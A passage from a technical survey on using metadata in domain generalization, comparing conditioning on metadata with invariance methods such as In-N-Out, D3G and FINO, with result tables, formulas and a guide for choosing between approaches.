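|---|---|---|---|
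| Sentiment of a sentence, five-point scale | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon ratings, average | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Amazon ratings, 10th percentile of reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 55.1% | 56.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv3 | Short description of the style | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| PACS, large DINOv3 | Short description of the style | 95.4% | 96.2% |

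The 41-point gain on sentiment may be weak evidence of how well the model would do on new people. The profile has 12 entries, including age, region, income and politics, so it may identify a single person. The paper states that the Amazon test reviewers are absent from training, but does not state this for the annotators. If some annotators appear in both sets, the model could recognize them from their profiles.

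A further experiment kept the language model's features fixed. Adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.4%, but raised a small neural network's from 55.1% to 78.5%. A linear classifier can learn that some groups give higher ratings, but not that they read certain sentences differently. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining the sentence with the profile, which could capture real differences in how people read or let the network memorize individuals.

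The Amazon result is the better test of generalization, with gains of just over one point. PACS should show little benefit because an image's style doesn't change its label. The gain is smaller for the large network than for the small one, as the theory predicts for more flexible models, but the medium-sized DINOv3 gained the most, at 2.7 points.

### Climate as an input and as a prediction target

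A model can also be trained to predict the metadata. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares the two uses in a setting with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, some of them from the test environments. The baseline ignores the metadata, a second model takes it as input, and a third first learns to predict it from the main input and then learns to predict the label from the resulting features.

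| Model | Land cover, familiar places | Land cover, Africa (OOD) | Cropland, familiar states | Cropland, new states (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.92% | 58.31% | 94.50% | 90.30% |
| Auxiliary inputs | 76.58% | 54.78% | 95.34% | 84.15% |
| Auxiliary targets | 72.48% | 61.03% | 95.12% | 91.63% |
| In-N-Out (both) | 77.43% | 61.53% | 95.45% | 91.94% |

For land cover, the auxiliary variables are climate data. Using them as inputs raised accuracy slightly outside Africa but lowered it by 3.5 points in Africa. The paper's text gives the loss as "over 4%", which does not match its own results. Anyone who decided whether to add climate data to the baseline by checking accuracy outside Africa would have added it and got worse results in Africa.

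Xie and colleagues explain the loss with a linear model. Let $w$ be the information in the satellite measurements that matters for the label, and $u$ further influences that the measurements do not capture. The label and the climate both depend on the two:

$$y = \theta_w^\top w + \theta_u^\top u + \varepsilon, \qquad z = A w + C u.$$

A model that receives the satellite data and $z$ can infer $u$, so it predicts better under the training conditions. But it has to estimate the coefficient of $z$ from limited data, and any error in that coefficient is multiplied by $z$. If the coefficient is off by 0.05, this adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error for $z$ between −1 and 1, but 0.25 at $z = 10$.

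In this model, the true relation between climate, satellite data and land cover is the same everywhere. An input can therefore harm performance just by taking values far from those in training, even if it isn't spurious and there is no posterior drift. The real loss in Africa could also have another cause, such as farming practices that change which land cover goes with a given climate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

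Using climate as a target avoids the problem because the final model never receives it. The satellite data can predict climate only through $w$, so pretraining finds $w$ and leaves fewer coefficients to estimate from the scarce labels. Xie and colleagues prove that, in the linear model with unlimited unlabelled data, the expected error is at most the baseline's under any test distribution. This includes the training distribution, but there the real model lost 3.4 points on land cover, so the linear theory must leave something out, perhaps features that distinguish types of land but do not help predict climate.

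The combined method, In-N-Out, has three steps:

1. Train a model with auxiliary inputs on the labelled data, and use it to label the unlabelled examples from familiar places.
2. Pretrain a second model to predict the auxiliary variables on all unlabelled data, including data from the new places.
3. Fine-tune the second model on the true labels and the labels from the first step.

The first model therefore works only where climate is a reliable input. The final model learns from the first model's labels and needs no climate data. Its gain over using auxiliary targets is 5 points in familiar places but only 0.5 points in Africa, which is within the margin of error.

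In-N-Out needs unlabelled data from the new environment. In a smaller version of the land-cover experiment, pretraining only on places outside Africa gave 57.7% in Africa, and pretraining only on African data gave 59.3%. The baseline was trained on only 10% of the available labels. This matters for ZIN's land-cover results because Lin and colleagues used the baseline's 58.31% as their figure for ERM.

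The cropland task shows the effect of range more directly. Its auxiliary variables are coordinates and measurements of vegetation. The training fields are in Iowa, Missouri and Illinois and the test fields are in Indiana and Kentucky, so none of the test coordinates appear in training. Accuracy in the test states fell by 6 points when the model received both variables as inputs, but rose by 1.5 points when it received only the vegetation measurements. A third task, recognizing gender in CelebA photographs, used yes-or-no attributes such as a beard, which cannot take values outside the training range. Adding these attributes as inputs raised accuracy both on images like those in training and on the test images of people wearing hats (from 72.6% to 77.4%).

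### Borrowing from similar environments

A model can also use metadata to decide which training environments a new one resembles. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, call their version D3G. It trains one network with a separate output head $f^{(d)}$ for each training environment $d$. For a new environment $t$, it averages the heads' predictions:

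$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}.$$

The weight $a_{dt}$ is the similarity of the two environments. It combines a fixed measure, such as the distance between two countries, with one that a small network learns from the metadata. A second loss trains the weighted average of the other heads to predict each example too, which imitates the test situation and helps heads with little data.

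The theory assumes that environments with similar metadata have similar prediction rules, and that the metadata of all environments, including the new one, are spread evenly over the same $r$-dimensional cube. Only training environments within a distance $B$ of the new one count. With $N$ training environments of at least $n$ examples each, the excess error is of the order

$$B + \sqrt{\frac{C/n}{N B^r}},$$

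where $C$ measures the complexity of the heads. A larger $B$ admits less similar environments, and a smaller one leaves fewer to average. The number within reach is roughly $N B^r$. With 24 environments and two-dimensional metadata, that is about two for $B = 0.3$ and a quarter of one for $B = 0.1$, so the guarantee requires many environments or very simple metadata.

The next table compares D3G with ERM and the best of more than 20 other methods. All of them received the metadata as inputs, so the comparison tests how each method uses the metadata.

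| Task and measure | ERM | Best other method | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, northern to southern US states: squared error | 0.445 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, eastern to western US states: squared error | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
| Land use in Asian countries: worst-group accuracy | 26.1% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Land use, FMoW from WILDS: worst-region accuracy | 34.9% | 37.6% | 39.5% |
| Binding of drugs to new proteins: AUC | 74.1% | 75.4% | 78.7% |

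D3G came first every time, even on the temperature tasks, where the test states lie outside the training region and the theory does not apply. Some of its gains are small compared with the spread between runs. In a simulation with five training environments, D3G failed on test environments with no training environment nearby.

On the Asian countries, a plain average of the heads scored 26.9%, the fixed similarities 27.4%, the learned similarities 21.2%, and the two kinds of similarity together 28.1%. The learned similarities were therefore useful only as a correction to real geographical information.

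D3G did less well when Zhu and colleagues ran it. It reached 54.2% on the sentiment task, far below the 90.5% of a model with the profile in its prompt. On Amazon reviews it scored 71.8%, slightly below ERM without metadata. They attribute these results to the large number of heads. The sentiment data have 1,481 annotators with about 40 labels each, too few to train a separate head well.

Both approaches need metadata for every environment. Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar (2026), in *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation*, require only a written description of the new one, such as a note that a machine vibrates more than usual. A large language model reads the description and repeatedly picks the most relevant of a few earlier data sets. Its choices give each data set $k$ a prior probability $\pi_k$ of being relevant, which the method then corrects with data:

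$$w_k = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{P(\text{data}_k \mid \text{relevant})}{P(\text{data}_k \mid \text{irrelevant})} + \log \frac{\pi_k}{1 - \pi_k}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The method needs some labelled examples from the new environment, but these also let it recover from a misleading description as they accumulate.

### Encouraging some metadata and suppressing others

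Gardès and colleagues combine the two strategies in FINO, their method for adapting pretrained image networks without task labels. For a metadata field with $M$ possible values, the method keeps a typical feature vector, or prototype, $p_m$ for each value. The loss for an image with features $\phi(x)$ and value $m$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\langle \phi(x), p_m \rangle / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(\langle \phi(x), p_j \rangle / \tau)},$$

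where $\tau$ is a constant. Minimizing it makes the features predict the field. To suppress a field, FINO reverses the gradient, which has a similar aim to the removal of scanner information from brain scans. The adapted network takes only the image as input, so users do not need the metadata at test time.

The table shows the fields chosen for each data set and the scores of a small classifier trained on the frozen features.

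| Data set | Encouraged | Suppressed | No adaptation | Adaptation on images only | FINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell microscopy: F1 | Antibody | | 42.2 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| iWildCam: macro F1 | | Time of day | 51.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| FMoW: worst-region accuracy | Subregion | Year | 45.0 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Chest radiographs: AUC | View position | | 75.9 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The largest gain over adaptation on images alone is 4.9 points, on FMoW. The choice of fields for FMoW fits the evidence on range, since the test images come from the same regions as the training images but from later years. Encouraging all 13 available FMoW fields, including year, gave 48.4%, no better than using no metadata.

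On iWildCam, encouraging all four fields, including time of day, scored 52.7, almost the same as the 52.9 for suppressing time of day. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having an extra training task rather than from making the features invariant. Gardès and colleagues chose the fields for FMoW and iWildCam based on results on validation data from environments outside the training set, so the method still depends on such data.

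Metadata also worked better than the task labels for shaping the features. On FMoW, using land-use labels gave about 48%, five points lower than using the two metadata fields. Shaping features with the labels favors any feature that predicts land use in the training data, including shortcuts.

### Choosing between conditioning and invariance

The choice between giving metadata to the model and removing the metadata's influence depends on whether the right answer for a given input varies with the metadata or only the spurious features do. It also depends on what users will know about the new environment.

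| Effect of the metadata | New environment's value | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the right answer | Known and well represented in training | Give the metadata to the model |
| Changes the right answer | Known but outside the training range | Borrow from similar environments, or collect some labels |
| Changes the right answer | Unknown | Use the metadata as a target in pretraining, and accept some unavoidable error |
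| Changes only spurious features | Known, in an environment seen in training | Give the metadata to the model if the relation is unlikely to change |
| Changes only spurious features | New or unknown | Use an invariance penalty or suppress the metadata |

Invariance to a reviewer's rating habits is the wrong aim, because two people can give the same text different ratings and both be right. Conditioning on the scanner gains little if the scanner alters only the look of an image, and it fails when the hospital buys a new machine. Timestamps are the hardest case for conditioning, because a deployed model always receives dates later than those in its training data. Days of the week and seasons recur, so they are safer inputs than the year.

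If it is unclear how metadata will affect a model, one can train it with and without them as inputs and compare the two versions on whole environments held out from training. For coordinates or dates, the held-out environments should lie at the edge of the range, because holding out the middle tests only interpolation.

Some metadata, such as a hospital's name, are related both to the right answer, through prevalence, and to spurious features such as the logo. Reweighting the training data to a common prevalence removes the shortcut from the image model, and each hospital can then adjust the output to its own prevalence. In the earlier example, the finding multiplies the odds of disease by 5. At a new hospital with a prevalence of 10%, which no training hospital had, the finding raises the odds from 1/9 to 5/9, a probability of 36%.
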